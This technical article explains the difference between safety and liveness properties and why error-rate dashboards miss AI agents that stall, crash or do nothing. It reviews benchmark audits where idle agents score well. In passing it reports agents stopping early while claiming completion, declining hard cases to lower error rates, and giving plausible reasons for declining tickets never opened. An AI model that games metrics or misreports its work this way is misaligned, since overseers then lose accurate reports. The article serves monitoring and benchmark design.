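# Liveness and progress monitoring for automated AI systems, alongside error-rate monitoring

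## Safety, liveness and what an error rate measures

Progress monitoring checks whether an automated system is still completing its assigned work, while error-rate monitoring tracks how often the system's attempts go wrong. Operators need both because a system can stop working without making any mistakes.

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer support tickets. An agent here is a language model working in a loop, in which it calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. A harness is the ordinary software that runs the loop, supplies the tools and decides when to stop. In this shop, the harness also fetches each new ticket from a queue and passes it to the model. At 23:40 the fetching routine hangs. Customers keep writing, and by 07:00 there are 140 tickets waiting. The error dashboard stays green throughout because it tracks failures among attempted replies, and the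 agent has attempted none since 23:40.

The dashboard is working correctly, but it covers only one kind of requirement, and the agent broke another. Computer scientists have called the two kinds safety and liveness since the 1970s.

### Two kinds of requirement

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides proofs about programs with several concurrent processes into two groups that need different techniques. The first group proves safety properties, which state that something will not happen. In Lamport's example, a program with correct input cannot stop without having produced the correct output. The second group proves liveness properties, which state that something must happen, and his example is that a program with correct input will eventually stop. A program that runs forever and produces nothing still satisfies the safety property, because it never stops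 with a wrong output.

("Safety" is a technical word here. Sending a customer the wrong tracking number breaks a safety property, even though nobody gets hurt.)

Lamport's longer example is close to the ticket queue. A producer puts messages into a buffer that holds at most *b* messages, and a consumer takes them out. The safety property is that the number of messages *n* always satisfies 0 ≤ *n* ≤ *b*, so the producer never writes to a full buffer and the consumer never reads from an empty one. The proof allows runs in which only one of the two processes ever gets a turn. If the consumer never gets a turn, the buffer fills up and the producer waits forever, but 0 ≤ *n* ≤ *b* stays true. Lamport has to exclude such runs only when he turns to liveness.

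*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives exact definitions of safety and liveness. It treats a run as an infinite sequence of states (a program that finishes just repeats its last state) and a property as the set of runs that meet a requirement. A property *P* is a safety property if every run outside *P* has some finite opening stretch that no continuation can bring back into *P*, so a violation happens at an identifiable point. *P* is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch can be continued into an infinite run in *P*. The paper's examples include mutual exclusion for safety (two processes never execute the same protected piece of code at once) and guaranteed service for liveness (every request for service eventually succeeds). For the shop, "no reply ever contains another customer's address" is a safety property and "every ticket eventually gets a reply" is a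 liveness property.

They also proved that every property of a run is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. For any property *P*, let *S* be the smallest safety property that contains it. Some runs may lie in *S* but outside *P*. These runs violate *P*, although at every point they could still have continued in a way that satisfied it. Let *L* be the set of all other runs. The runs in both *S* and *L* are then exactly the runs in *P*. *L* is a liveness property because every opening stretch of a run has a continuation in *L*. If one had none, all its continuations would lie in *S* but outside *P*, and removing them from *S* would leave a smaller safety property that still contained *P*, which contradicts the choice of *S*. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor re-proved the theorem by another route in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) and checked the proof by computer.

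So "the agent answers every ticket correctly" splits into "it never sends a wrong answer" and "it eventually sends an answer". A team that monitors only the first leaves out everything in *L*, including the overnight failure.

### What a monitor can conclude from part of a run

A monitor is a program that reads the events of a run as they happen and issues a verdict. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives it three possible verdicts. The verdict is true if every possible continuation of the run meets the requirement, false if every possible continuation breaks it, and unknown otherwise. Once the monitor issues a verdict of true or false, that verdict is permanent.

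A monitor checking that "every ticket eventually gets a reply" can never issue the verdict "false". If 140 tickets are waiting at seven in the morning, the fetching routine might recover at 7:01 and the agent might then work through them all. The same holds a day or a year later, because a liveness property is by definition one that some continuation can always satisfy. The monitor can't issue "true" for this property either, because another ticket can always arrive and wait forever. Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues (2025), in *Time for Timed Monitorability*, use nearly the same example, a requirement that every request is eventually granted, and call monitoring it futile. Amjad and colleagues likewise conclude that no run-time monitor will ever be useful for a similar property about requests and acknowledgements.

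Safety violations are easier to observe than liveness violations. Lamport (2019) explains in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* that anyone who finds a broken safety property can point to the place in the run where it broke.

The impossibility rests on two assumptions, and either can fail. The first is that the run is still going. *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2022) distinguishes online monitoring, where more events can always come, from offline monitoring, where the whole sequence is known and a liveness violation can be detected. If the shop retires the agent for good and keeps the log, any unanswered tickets in it are definite failures.

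The other assumption is that the monitor has no information about the system, so any continuation counts as possible. In an example from Lamport, a variable *x* starts at 1, and every step that changes it multiplies it by a whole number from 2 to 7. The requirement is that *x* be odd infinitely often. On its own, this is a liveness property, and no finite record can refute it. But after a single multiplication by 2, 4 or 6, *x* stays even forever, so an observer who knows the multiplication rule can tell immediately that the requirement cannot be met. The equivalent in the shop would be a ticket locked by a process that has since exited, in a harness that cannot release the lock. A monitor with the locking rules built in could report that the ticket can never be answered. This is also why Alpern and Schneider list freedom from deadlock among the safety properties. Deadlock, the state in which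 parts of a system wait for one another and none can continue, occurs at an identifiable moment.

For most agents, nobody has such a model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes verifying a whole system in advance as currently impractical when the pipeline contains a large language model, and recommends run-time checks as a supplement. Engineers can analyse the harness, which is ordinary code, but the language model inside it is, for this purpose, close to a black box.

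If no observation can refute a liveness property, the property may be meaningless. Edsger Dijkstra had raised a similar objection to fairness, roughly the assumption that no process waits forever while others run. Schneider and Lamport (1988), in *Another Position Paper on Fairness*, replied that the same argument would make termination a meaningless requirement too. A better defence, which they left out, is that the concept helps people reason about concurrent programs. That justifies liveness as a tool for designers, but an operator needs a condition that can trigger an alarm.

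### Adding a deadline

Replacing "eventually" with a time limit turns a liveness requirement into a safety property. Take the requirement "Every ticket gets a reply within 30 minutes". If a ticket arrives at 00:05 and has no reply by 00:35, the requirement is broken and nothing the agent does afterwards can mend it. In *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, Henzinger (1992) observed that a response within a certain time has many of the characteristics of safety, while an eventual response is a classic case of liveness. He explained the difference by defining safety and liveness relative to a condition, such as the progress of time.

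A stalled agent produces no events, so a monitor that runs only when an event arrives will stall too, and the monitor therefore needs its own clock. In the definitions of Grosen and colleagues, a verdict depends on the current time as well as the recorded events, and it can become conclusive just because time has passed. In one of their worked examples, the last event occurs at time 7, when the verdict is still unknown. The verdict is definite at time 22, although no further event has occurred.

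They also consider the earliest moment at which a definite verdict is possible, since querying the monitor before then is a waste of effort. For the shop, this sets a minimum detection time. The routine hangs at 23:40, but if the next ticket arrives at 00:05, a monitor of the 30-minute rule cannot report a violation until 00:35, 55 minutes into the failure.

The table applies the three verdicts to several requirements on the shop's agent, assuming the run is still going and the monitor has no model of the system.

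| Requirement | Can part of a run confirm it? | Can part of a run refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| No reply ever contains another customer's address | No | Yes |
| This particular ticket eventually gets a reply | Yes | No |
| Every ticket eventually gets a reply | No | No |
| This particular ticket gets a reply within 30 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Every ticket gets a reply within 30 minutes | No | Yes |

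Tools that claim to check liveness at run time check versions of it that have a deadline. Liu and Stoller (2020), in *Assurance of Distributed Algorithms and Systems*, explain that any execution of a practical system is finite, so their framework checks bounded liveness, meaning that the good event happens within a specified time. Their checker is a separate process that intercepts the messages other processes send and receive. It can't read those processes' private memory, so it infers their state approximately and with some delay.

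Alarms also need a time limit. Bollig describes a system that, after an internal fault, can go on producing normal-looking output for an arbitrarily long time before the output changes. An observer is certain to detect the fault eventually, but the delay has no upper bound across all runs. "The monitor will detect the fault" is itself a liveness property, and an operator should be as wary of it as of "the ticket will get a reply".

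The deadline is a stronger requirement than "every ticket eventually gets a reply", so some good runs violate it. Suppose a refund request needs a confirmation from the warehouse, which takes 40 minutes, and the agent replies at minute 45. The agent did nothing wrong and met the original requirement, but the monitor flagged the run at minute 30. Without the deadline, no monitor could have raised that false alarm, or any alarm about an unanswered ticket. A longer deadline flags fewer slow but healthy runs and leaves real stalls undetected for longer, so the right length depends on how long good work normally takes.

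### Error rates, objectives and budgets

Most operators work with three terms from site reliability engineering, a discipline developed at Google for running large online services, rather than with temporal formulas. A service level indicator measures how well the service is doing, usually as the number of good events divided by the number of events that count. A service level objective is a target for that indicator over a stated period. The error budget is the amount of failure the objective allows.

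Suppose the shop's indicator is the share of attempted replies that succeed, and the objective is 99.5% over 30 days. If the agent attempts 12,000 replies in that time, the budget is 0.5% of 12,000, or 60 failed replies. After 45 failures the team has 15 left. Many teams ship changes freely while plenty of the budget remains, then stop shipping and make repairs when it runs out.

The error rate is the complement of such an indicator: the number of failed units divided by the number attempted over a period. An error-rate target is like a safety property in that, once the 30 days are over, a finite record is enough to show that the agent missed it. Unlike a requirement that errors never occur, it allows some errors, and checking it requires counting. *SoK* notes that a simple temporal logic about past events can express "an alarm fires within *k* steps" but not a bound on a rate over a rolling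 window, because that logic has no arithmetic.

An agent's error rate can be measured per call, per step or per task. One ticket is a task. The agent may take a dozen steps to handle it, and each step may involve several calls to the model or to tools. Harnesses commonly log calls because calls return status codes that are easy to count, but every call can succeed while the reply goes to the wrong customer or is never sent. A 0.2% error rate is therefore close to meaningless unless the unit is stated. Whichever unit the shop chose, its agent used none of the error budget after 23:40, because all three rates count attempts.

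Research on checking agents also seems to favor safety properties. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of how people specify and verify agents, finds that temporal logic dominates the specifications. It introduces temporal logic as the language of safety properties, although the logic can express "eventually" as well as "never". TemporalGuard, one of the tools in *SoK*, treats a conversation with a language model as a run and checks it against safety policies about what has happened so far. Such a policy can catch a forbidden message, but it can catch a missing one only if it includes a deadline.

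### Two meanings of "liveness"

The word "liveness" causes trouble in practice because operators also use it to mean only that a process responds, which is a much weaker property. A liveness check usually sends the process a small request, and the supervising software restarts the process if no response comes within a few seconds.

The shop's harness would have passed its health checks all night. The routine that fetches tickets had hung, but the part of the harness that handles health checks responded every time, so the supervising software had no failed check to trigger a restart. A process can respond to such checks forever and never complete another ticket, which violates the formal liveness property. By the argument about deadlines, "the process always responds within ten seconds" is formally a safety property rather than a liveness property, which is why software can check it.

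The term has caused confusion from the start. Lamport warned in a 1977 footnote that his "safety" and "liveness" were not equivalent to the same words in the theory of Petri nets, an earlier way of modelling concurrent systems.

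## How a system that does nothing passes an error-rate check

The overnight failure at the shop was total. The agent attempted nothing, so it could make no errors. A partial failure also passes the error-rate check, and it can even push the error rate below its level on a good day.

### Three days of tickets

Suppose a larger shop receives 1,000 tickets a day and sets a 3% limit on its agent's error rate, which is the number of tickets the agent answered wrongly divided by the number it handled. On day 1 the agent handles 950 tickets and gets 19 wrong. On day 2 it slows down, handles only 40 and gets them all right. On day 3 it handles none.

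| Day | Arrived | Handled | Wrong | Wrong ÷ handled | Wrong ÷ arrived | Correct ÷ arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 950 | 19 | 2% | 1.9% | 93.1% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 40 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 0% |

No alarm sounds on any of the three days, even though the number of customers who get a correct answer falls from 931 to 40 to zero. If nobody else answers the remaining tickets, 2,010 are waiting by the end of day 3.

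The 0% error rate on day 2 is weak evidence even about quality. An agent with a true error rate of 5%, well over the limit, would handle 40 tickets without a mistake about 13% of the time.

On day 3 the error rate is 0 divided by 0, and what the dashboard shows depends on how it was written, probably without this case in mind. A script that guards against division by zero may substitute a zero, which looks like a day without errors. A line chart may leave a gap. A tile that displays the latest available value will keep showing the 0% from day 2. The alarm won't go off either, because in standard floating-point arithmetic 0/0 produces a special value called "not a number", and any test of whether that value exceeds 3% is false.

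*Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter rule for their system, which compares language models on particular business applications. If a quantity has no data behind it, its panel must read "not measured" rather than show a zero or a blank. Each score must also include its denominator. The software checks that field's content as well as its presence, because a denominator consisting only of spaces once got through.

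Averaging over a longer period doesn't help. Pooled over the three days, the shop's error rate is 19 out of 990, or 1.9%. It will stay at 1.9% as long as the agent is idle and day 1 remains in the window.

### Dividing by attempts instead of arrivals

Dividing wrong answers by the tickets that arrived, instead of the tickets the agent handled, does little on its own to fix the check. The table shows that the error rate is then 1.9% on day 1 and 0% on days 2 and 3. Day 3 now has a defined error rate, but it still passes the check.

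The numerator has to change too. If the shop counts every ticket that did not get a correct answer as a failure, the failure rate is 6.9% on day 1, 96% on day 2 and 100% on day 3. This catches the collapse, but it also puts day 1 over the 3% limit, because 50 tickets went unhandled on what everyone considered a normal day. The shop therefore needs a different target for the new measure.

Arrivals also have to be counted somewhere the agent and its harness can't affect, such as the web form where customers submit their tickets. In the overnight failure, the routine that fetched tickets from the queue hung. If the harness counts arrivals as it fetches tickets, it counts none while that routine is hung, and the ratio is again 0/0.

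Some arrivals don't belong in the day's denominator. Spam needs no reply, and a ticket that came in at 23:55 isn't a failure if it's still unanswered at midnight. With a deadline like the one described earlier, the shop can count only the tickets whose deadline fell on that day.

One reasonable argument for counting only attempts is that an agent shouldn't be blamed for work it had no chance to do. Grynets and colleagues faced this problem with an agent that translates database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. During one outage, the agent could not reach its model provider, and the test software recorded 109 units of code as failed translations. The team now labels such units "inconclusive". That label is right for measuring how well the model translates, but anyone waiting for the new database still has 109 untranslated units.

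The solution is to count each outcome separately and check that the counts add up to the total. The migration agent has separate labels for units it tried and failed to translate, units it never tried because something upstream had failed, and units it can't handle at all. The shop could likewise put every due ticket into one of four groups (correct, wrong, declined or waiting) and check each day that the four sum to the number due. It could then compute an error rate on attempts and still see how many tickets that rate leaves out.

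### Successful calls, unfinished tasks

Suppose the shop logs errors per call, with the same 3% limit. One day the agent works through 40 tickets at 12 calls each. Of those 480 calls, 24 fail, and the 5% error rate sets off the alarm.

Then a forty-first ticket arrives. The agent searches the order history, reads the result, and searches again with slightly different words, repeating this for 500 calls. Every call returns successfully, but the agent never replies to the customer. These calls lower the error rate to 24 out of 980, or 2.4%, which is back within the limit, so the alarm clears.

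Switching to a per-task rate does not necessarily fix this. Many harnesses record a task's outcome only when the task ends, so an unfinished task appears in neither the numerator nor the denominator. The harness has to count the task when work begins and record a failure if the task exceeds a set limit. The migration agent, for example, gets at most five attempts and 900 seconds to translate a group of related units. If it doesn't succeed within those limits, the software marks the group as failed, so an endless repair is counted as an error.

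### Rules that hold because nothing happened

Teams often write their requirements as rules about everything the agent does, such as "Every refund the agent issues is correct." On a day when the agent issues no refunds, there are none that could break the rule, so the rule is true. Logicians call this vacuous truth. A check of this rule will therefore pass both on a day when the agent examined 200 refund requests and paid the right ones and on a day when the agent was switched off.

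The cheapest defence is to print the number of cases next to the verdict. "0 wrong out of 0 issued" at least invites a question. A better one is a second rule that the idle agent breaks, such as "every refund that is due goes out within two days". (A related problem, in which the check itself silently runs no code, belongs with the failures of monitors.)

Vacuous truth also occurs in scoring software in less obvious forms. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. The benchmark has an agent download trade-style records from a deliberately unreliable service, clean them and submit the result. The original scorer judged correctness by comparing the number of rows submitted with the number the agent had stated, and did not check whether they were the right rows. An agent that submits no rows and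 states a count of zero passes that comparison.

Zhang and colleagues gave the scorer an empty data file with well-formed metadata and a tidy log. The empty file scored 0.648 out of 1, about two-thirds of the 0.987 that the correct data scored. Real models also received credit without producing correct data. On a task about removing duplicate records, Llama-3.3-70B averaged 0.523 from the original scorer, although its submissions contained no correct records.

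The team wrote a second scorer that compares the submitted records with the true ones, and used it for the headline results. They say they deliberately kept the original scorer as the default in the released benchmark so that it can be studied. Anyone who runs ComtradeBench with the default settings will therefore get the faulty scores.

### Declining the hard cases

An agent can also lower its error rate by declining hard tasks. Suppose 800 of the shop's 1,000 tickets are easy, with a 1% error rate, and 200 are hard, with a 15% error rate. An agent that answers everything gets 8 easy and 30 hard tickets wrong, or 3.8%, and misses the target. If it declines all the hard tickets, it gets 8 out of 800 wrong, or 1%, and passes, but it answers only 792 tickets correctly instead of 962.

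Machine-learning researchers have a standard pair of measures for this. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied classifiers that may refuse to answer. Such a classifier has two parts: a function *f* that gives an answer for a case *x*, and a function *g* that is 1 if the classifier accepts the case and 0 if it declines. Let *ℓ* be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and let E stand for the average over all cases. Then

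coverage: *φ* = E[*g*(*X*)]

selective risk: *r* = E[*ℓ*(*f*(*X*), *Y*) · *g*(*X*)] / *φ*

where *Y* is the true answer. Coverage is the share of cases the classifier accepts, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. In the shop, coverage is handled ÷ arrived and selective risk is wrong ÷ handled. The 3% limit is thus a limit on selective risk with no condition on coverage.

Customers care about the share of arrivals that get a correct answer, which is *φ*(1 − *r*). This share is 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931 on day 1 and 0.04 × 1 = 0.04 on day 2. On day 3, *φ* is zero and *r* is undefined, but the share is still zero.

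A system that can roughly predict which cases it will get wrong can reduce its risk by reducing its coverage, and can usually bring the risk close to zero if there is no minimum number of cases it must answer. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that under ideal conditions (no noise in the data, and a correct rule among those the learner considers) a learner can guarantee no errors at all on the cases it answers. They also studied how much coverage it can keep while doing so. Comparing two systems on selective risk alone tells you very little unless they have the same coverage.

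A prominent current measure has a similar gap. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models, runs a factual knowledge test called AA-Omniscience, in which a model may decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which the model guessed instead of declining, out of those it did not answer correctly.

A model that declined every question would score 0%, the best possible result. The measure can also rank a model that gives fewer wrong answers below one that gives more. On a test of 100 questions, a model that answers 95 correctly and guesses wrongly on the other five has a hallucination rate of 100%. A model that answers ten correctly, guesses wrongly on nine and declines the remaining 81 has a rate of 10%.

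Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate is useful because it describes what a model does when it doesn't know something, and the firm publishes accuracy separately. It would be a mistake to set a target for the hallucination rate alone. The firm also has an index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives no points for declining. A model that declines every question scores zero on this index, which still puts it ahead of any model that is wrong more often than it is right.

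### What idle agents have scored

Several teams have measured the score an agent gets for doing nothing by scoring a null agent, which takes no actions, the same way as real agents.

The best-known result concerns τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer and may change a database, following a written policy. The scorer compares the final database with the expected one and, for some tasks, checks the replies for required text. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran an agent that returned immediately without doing anything. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model when τ-bench came out, had passed 35% of the airline tasks.

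A do-nothing agent can pass because some tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, when a customer asks to cancel a non-refundable ticket, the agent should look up the booking and refuse. The correct final state is an unchanged database, and the scorer doesn't require any particular text, so an agent passes even if it never reads the request. The airline part has many such tasks and the retail part has few, which explains why the do-nothing agent scores 38% on airline and 6% on retail.

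τ-bench also reports how often an agent passes the same task on every one of *k* tries. For a real agent this figure tends to fall as *k* grows, because its behaviour varies from one try to the next. The idle agent does the same thing every time and stays at 38% for any *k*. On a measure meant to capture reliability, its lead over a real agent widens.

Zhang and colleagues later put an empty run through τ-bench's released scorer, and it passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks, or 4.3%. The earlier figure of 6% would be about seven tasks. Both teams describe the same condition (no change to the database and no required text), and neither explains the difference. An edit to the task files between the two tests could have caused it, but that is a guess. The flaw was still there in 2026, which matters more than the difference between the two counts.

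Zhu and colleagues found the same kind of fault in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. Some of its questions have no answer, and the language model that grades them accepts an empty reply as correct. An agent that does nothing passes about 4.4% of the tasks.

In the database migration project, Grynets and colleagues found that an empty migration outscored their real agent on every headline metric they had published up to then. One of these was behavioural fidelity, which compares what the translated code prints with what the original prints on Oracle. The software gave two empty outputs a similarity of 1.0, another case of vacuous truth. The original code printed nothing in 11 of the first 20 units in the test set, so an empty migration scores at least 0.55 on those 20 units.

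Another headline metric in that project was whether PostgreSQL accepted the translated code. PostgreSQL accepts a function without checking that the things its body refers to exist, so almost any code passes if it is wrapped in a function. The team estimates that about 78% of the acceptances proved nothing.

In the most extreme case, an empty submission received full marks on WildClawBench, a benchmark of long real-world tasks. The grader gave the credit without checking that there was anything to grade, and the agent had not looked for a loophole. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this case in its audit of 15 agent benchmarks for misleading scores.

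Corrections have been uneven. The migration team made the clearest change. It now compares each translated unit with a run on a real Oracle database, and by that standard 108 of 216 units were demonstrably correct. Shao and colleagues rescored the WildClawBench case with a check that the submission is valid, which lowered the score from 1 to 0, but only within their own audit. Zhu and colleagues repaired a different benchmark, CVE-Bench, and left τ-bench for its maintainers to fix. Interpreting a τ-bench airline score requires knowing which version of the tasks and scorer produced it.

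Many scorers correctly fail a system that does nothing. Zhang and colleagues tried tool calls with empty arguments on 400 entries from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models write correct calls, and the scorer rejected all 400. Zhu and colleagues report that a do-nothing agent scores 0% on BIRD, a benchmark of database queries. But such tests are rare. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA came with results for anything they would count as a trivial agent, and that was a search engine.

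### The null-agent test

Grynets and colleagues turned their experience into a rule. Let *f* be a metric on which higher is better, *a*∅ the null agent and *a*ref a reference agent that does real work. A team may use *f* as a headline metric only if

*f*(*a*∅) + *ε* ≤ *f*(*a*ref), with *ε* > 0.

The working agent has to outperform an idle one by some margin. Depending on the job, an idle agent is one that produces an empty migration, gives an empty answer or makes no tool calls.

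On day 1, the reference day for the shop, the share of arrivals answered correctly is 0.931 for the real agent and 0 for the null agent, so this metric passes with any reasonable margin. The share of handled tickets without an error fails, because it is 0.98 for the real agent but either undefined for the null agent or, on a dashboard that turns 0/0 into a zero error rate, a perfect 1. The airline part of τ-bench also fails, with 0.38 for the null agent and 0.35 for the GPT-4o agent.

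The team applies the rule most strictly to automatic improvement. If software repeatedly rewrites an agent's prompt to raise a score, and inaction scores well, the rewrites will push the agent towards inaction or something equally useless. Tuning the migration prompt for acceptance by PostgreSQL would have taught the agent to hide its statements inside function bodies. The team saw the beginnings of this in two early versions of the prompt, which differed in just this respect.

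The test's result depends on the reference agent. A stronger agent that passes 60% of the airline tasks beats the null agent's 38% by 22 points, although the benchmark is as flawed as before. Publishing the null agent's score is therefore better than publishing only "passed", and Zhu and colleagues include this in their checklist for benchmark reports. Subtracting 38 points from every agent's score isn't a sound correction, because a real agent may act wrongly on some of the impossible tasks and fail them. Reporting scores for the possible and impossible tasks separately avoids this problem.

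A metric can pass the null-agent test and still give full credit for other worthless behaviour. Zhu and colleagues tried an agent that dumps the whole database into its reply, and it passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, slightly more than the idle agent. On ComtradeBench, invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct ones.

Operators can run a similar test for a live service. They replay a day of recorded tickets, replace the agent with a process that accepts none of them, and check that at least one alarm goes off. It doesn't have to be the error-rate alarm, because that alarm measures the quality of attempts and an idle agent makes none. But if the 3% limit is the shop's only alarm, nothing will go off all day, and the shop will discover the gap in its monitoring from the test instead of from its customers.

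### When doing nothing is the right answer

Sometimes, though, an agent should do nothing. The customer with the non-refundable ticket should not get a refund. If τ-bench gave credit only for changes to the database, it would favour agents that hand out money against the policy. Deleting the impossible tasks would leave untested whether agents break the policy in this way.

The objection is correct. τ-bench can reasonably give credit for an unchanged database, but its fault is that the scorer doesn't check for any sign that the agent decided to leave it unchanged. An agent that handles the request properly looks up the booking, finds that it is non-refundable and tells the customer. The first two steps appear in the log of tool calls and the third in the conversation, so a scorer could require all three.

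*DrugTargetWorld* (Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues, 2026) tries to reward restraint in its scoring, and it shows how hard such scoring is to design well. The benchmark generates 20 simulated medical databases, each with its own hidden causes of heart disease, and the agent has to work out which proteins drive the disease. One of the databases has no such protein, so the right answer there is to name none.

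In that world the part of the score for identifying proteins, worth 30 points, works as follows:

- An agent that names a protein as a cause gets 0, with a narrow exception for pairs it has said it can't tell apart.
- An agent that names no cause and says nothing further gets 15.
- An agent that names no cause but lists proteins that only look like causes, and gives the source of the false signal for each, gets 30 times the share of its rejections that are correct.

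The scoring sensibly gives a false claim less than an empty submission, and an empty submission less than a reasoned rejection, though it is a little generous in giving the full 30 points for a single correct rejection. However, the scorer treats a missing submission as an empty one, so an agent that ran out of turns without submitting anything also gets 15 points. Eight runs received those 15 points, and six of them had submitted nothing.

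The results for Devstral Small, the weakest of the nine models, show this effect. It identified no true cause in any of its 60 runs, and 54 of those runs ended without a readable submission. It still averaged 0.75 out of 30 points for identifying proteins. That is 45 points over 60 runs, which matches three awards of 15, one for each run in the world with no causes. Those points made up nearly all of its total benchmark score. The instructions warned agents that a run without a submission scores nothing, and applying that rule in the scorer would have prevented the problem.

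Other parts of the same scoring system better distinguish an agent that withholds judgment from one that does nothing. For each true cause, the agent has to say whether a drug should inhibit or activate the protein. The right direction earns full credit and an explicit "unknown" earns half, which is what a coin flip would earn on average, so the agent gains nothing by guessing. A cause the agent never named earns nothing. Some worlds also contain pairs of proteins that the data can't tell apart. Recognising such a pair earns up to 17.5 of 25 points, while picking one protein without experimental evidence earns none. An agent can't collect these points by declaring everything uncertain, because each unfounded declaration lowers its score.

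The shop can apply the same principle to declined tickets. A decline counts as earned only if the log shows that the agent opened the relevant order, chose a reason from a fixed list and passed the ticket to a person who received it. Staff then review a sample. Suppose the agent declines the 200 hard tickets, and reviewers find that 40 out of a sample of 50 did need a person. The shop can then estimate that 160 of the 200 declines were justified. Adding the 792 correct answers, it estimates that the agent handled 952 of the 1,000 tickets properly. The idle agent scores zero because it has left every ticket waiting and recorded no declines.

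The entries in that log should come from the harness, not from the agent's own account of its work, because an agent can give a plausible reason for declining a ticket it never opened.

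## The ways an automated system stops making progress

The hung routine left the shop's agent idle overnight. A system can also stall because its parts are waiting for one another, or run constantly without completing anything anyone needs. An alarm triggered by inactivity will detect a crashed agent but not the agent that searched the same order history 500 times.

### Idle: crashed, hung or never started

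A crash is the simplest stall. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project at the AI company Anthropic in early 2026 where a script kept restarting coding agents in an endless loop. One agent accidentally ran a command that killed the script, which ended that agent's loop. An error-rate monitor would have recorded at most one failed call, because the agent made no calls after that.

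Some crashes leave the program running. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) reports a long session of Gemini-CLI, a Google coding agent, in which the model provider rejected one malformed request and then every prompt after it. The per-call error rate shows this failure only while someone keeps sending prompts.

Chen and colleagues sorted 255 bug reports about four agent tools by what the user saw. They found 71 crashes, 33 retry loops and nine hangs, but the largest group was 108 reports of wrong results that came without warning. They kept only bugs that depend on a particular response from the model, which excludes network faults, so the nine hangs probably understate how often agents hang.

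A harness can also make a crashed run look finished. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which a lead agent directs several others. In 26 of them, the lead agent stopped because the model provider's content filter rejected one of its requests. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A monitor that counts finished tasks would record 25 completions. Checking that each answer appears in the agents' steps would catch these cases.

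A hung call never returns, so it produces no error, and at first it looks the same as a slow call. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which gives agents three hours for each command-line task, found that agents spent 48% to 76% of a run waiting for the model. A step took 23 seconds with the fastest model and 141 seconds with the slowest, so two minutes without a response would be suspicious for the fastest model but normal for the slowest. The useful measurement is how long the oldest open call has been running, compared with how long such calls usually take for that model.

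Work can also sit in a queue that no process is reading. This happened during a large outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, on 20 October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, most operations of Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand, had recovered by 2:24 AM, but the part that fetches messages from customers' queues had failed and did not restart automatically. Engineers restored it at 4:40 AM and cleared the backlog by 6:00 AM. Measuring the age of the oldest message directly from the queue would have revealed the stall.

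### Idle: stopped early

An agent may also declare a task finished when it isn't. The harness then ends the loop and records a completion, so the error-rate monitor counts the stall as a success.

In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks, an agent using GPT-5.4 had to book a ride. It reported the fare and arrival time correctly, then stopped after eight of its 50 allowed steps without pressing the final "Request" button. It scored 0.80 out of 1 even though it had not ordered the ride.

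Early stopping seems to get much worse as the workload grows. *SkillHorizon* (2026), which builds long tasks out of smaller skills, looked at final answers that failed its checks. On the smallest workloads, 2.4% of these came from agents that had completed under a quarter of their goals and left more than 60% of their allowance unused. On the largest workloads, 47.5% did.

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) has the best figures on when current models stop working on a task. It tested 14 models on 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The tasks had no pass mark, so the agent had to judge when its work was good enough. In 91% of 2,912 runs, the agent submitted its work before time ran out. On average, GPT-6 Astra used 95% of the time, Claude Fable 5.2 used 86%, Claude Opus 5.5 used 75%, and Inkling, a weaker model, used 8%.

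Unused time doesn't prove that an agent stopped too soon. Claude Fable 5.2 left more time unused than GPT-6 Astra but scored higher, 54.6% against 44.2%. All six models that Cole and colleagues tested at several time limits did better with more time, but on two tasks an extra hour in a new run added only half a point. Inkling's 8% is more likely to be a sign of stopping too soon, because its average score was 1.1%.

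A quick claim of completion deserves a check. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the median successful run took 57 minutes, and many early claims of completion were false. The check has to examine the result itself, such as whether a booking exists.

### Waiting: deadlocks, locks and missing replies

Suppose the shop runs two agents. One has locked a customer's order record and needs the refund record, while the other has locked the refund record and needs the order record. Neither can continue, which is called a deadlock. If lock requests have no time limit, neither agent returns an error. Software that records which agent holds each lock and which is waiting for it can detect the circular wait directly.

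Real agents often handle locks less carefully than this. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, 2026) describes experiments at Cursor, a code editor company, in which hundreds of agents worked on one software project. At first all agents had equal rank. They coordinated by claiming tasks and updating their status in a shared file, and a lock kept two agents from claiming the same task.

Agents held the file's lock too long or never released it. Some failed while holding it, some tried to acquire a lock they already had, and some changed the file without locking it. Agents waiting for a lock that a failed agent still holds are as stuck as they would be in a deadlock, though this isn't strictly a deadlock because the agents aren't waiting on each other in a cycle.

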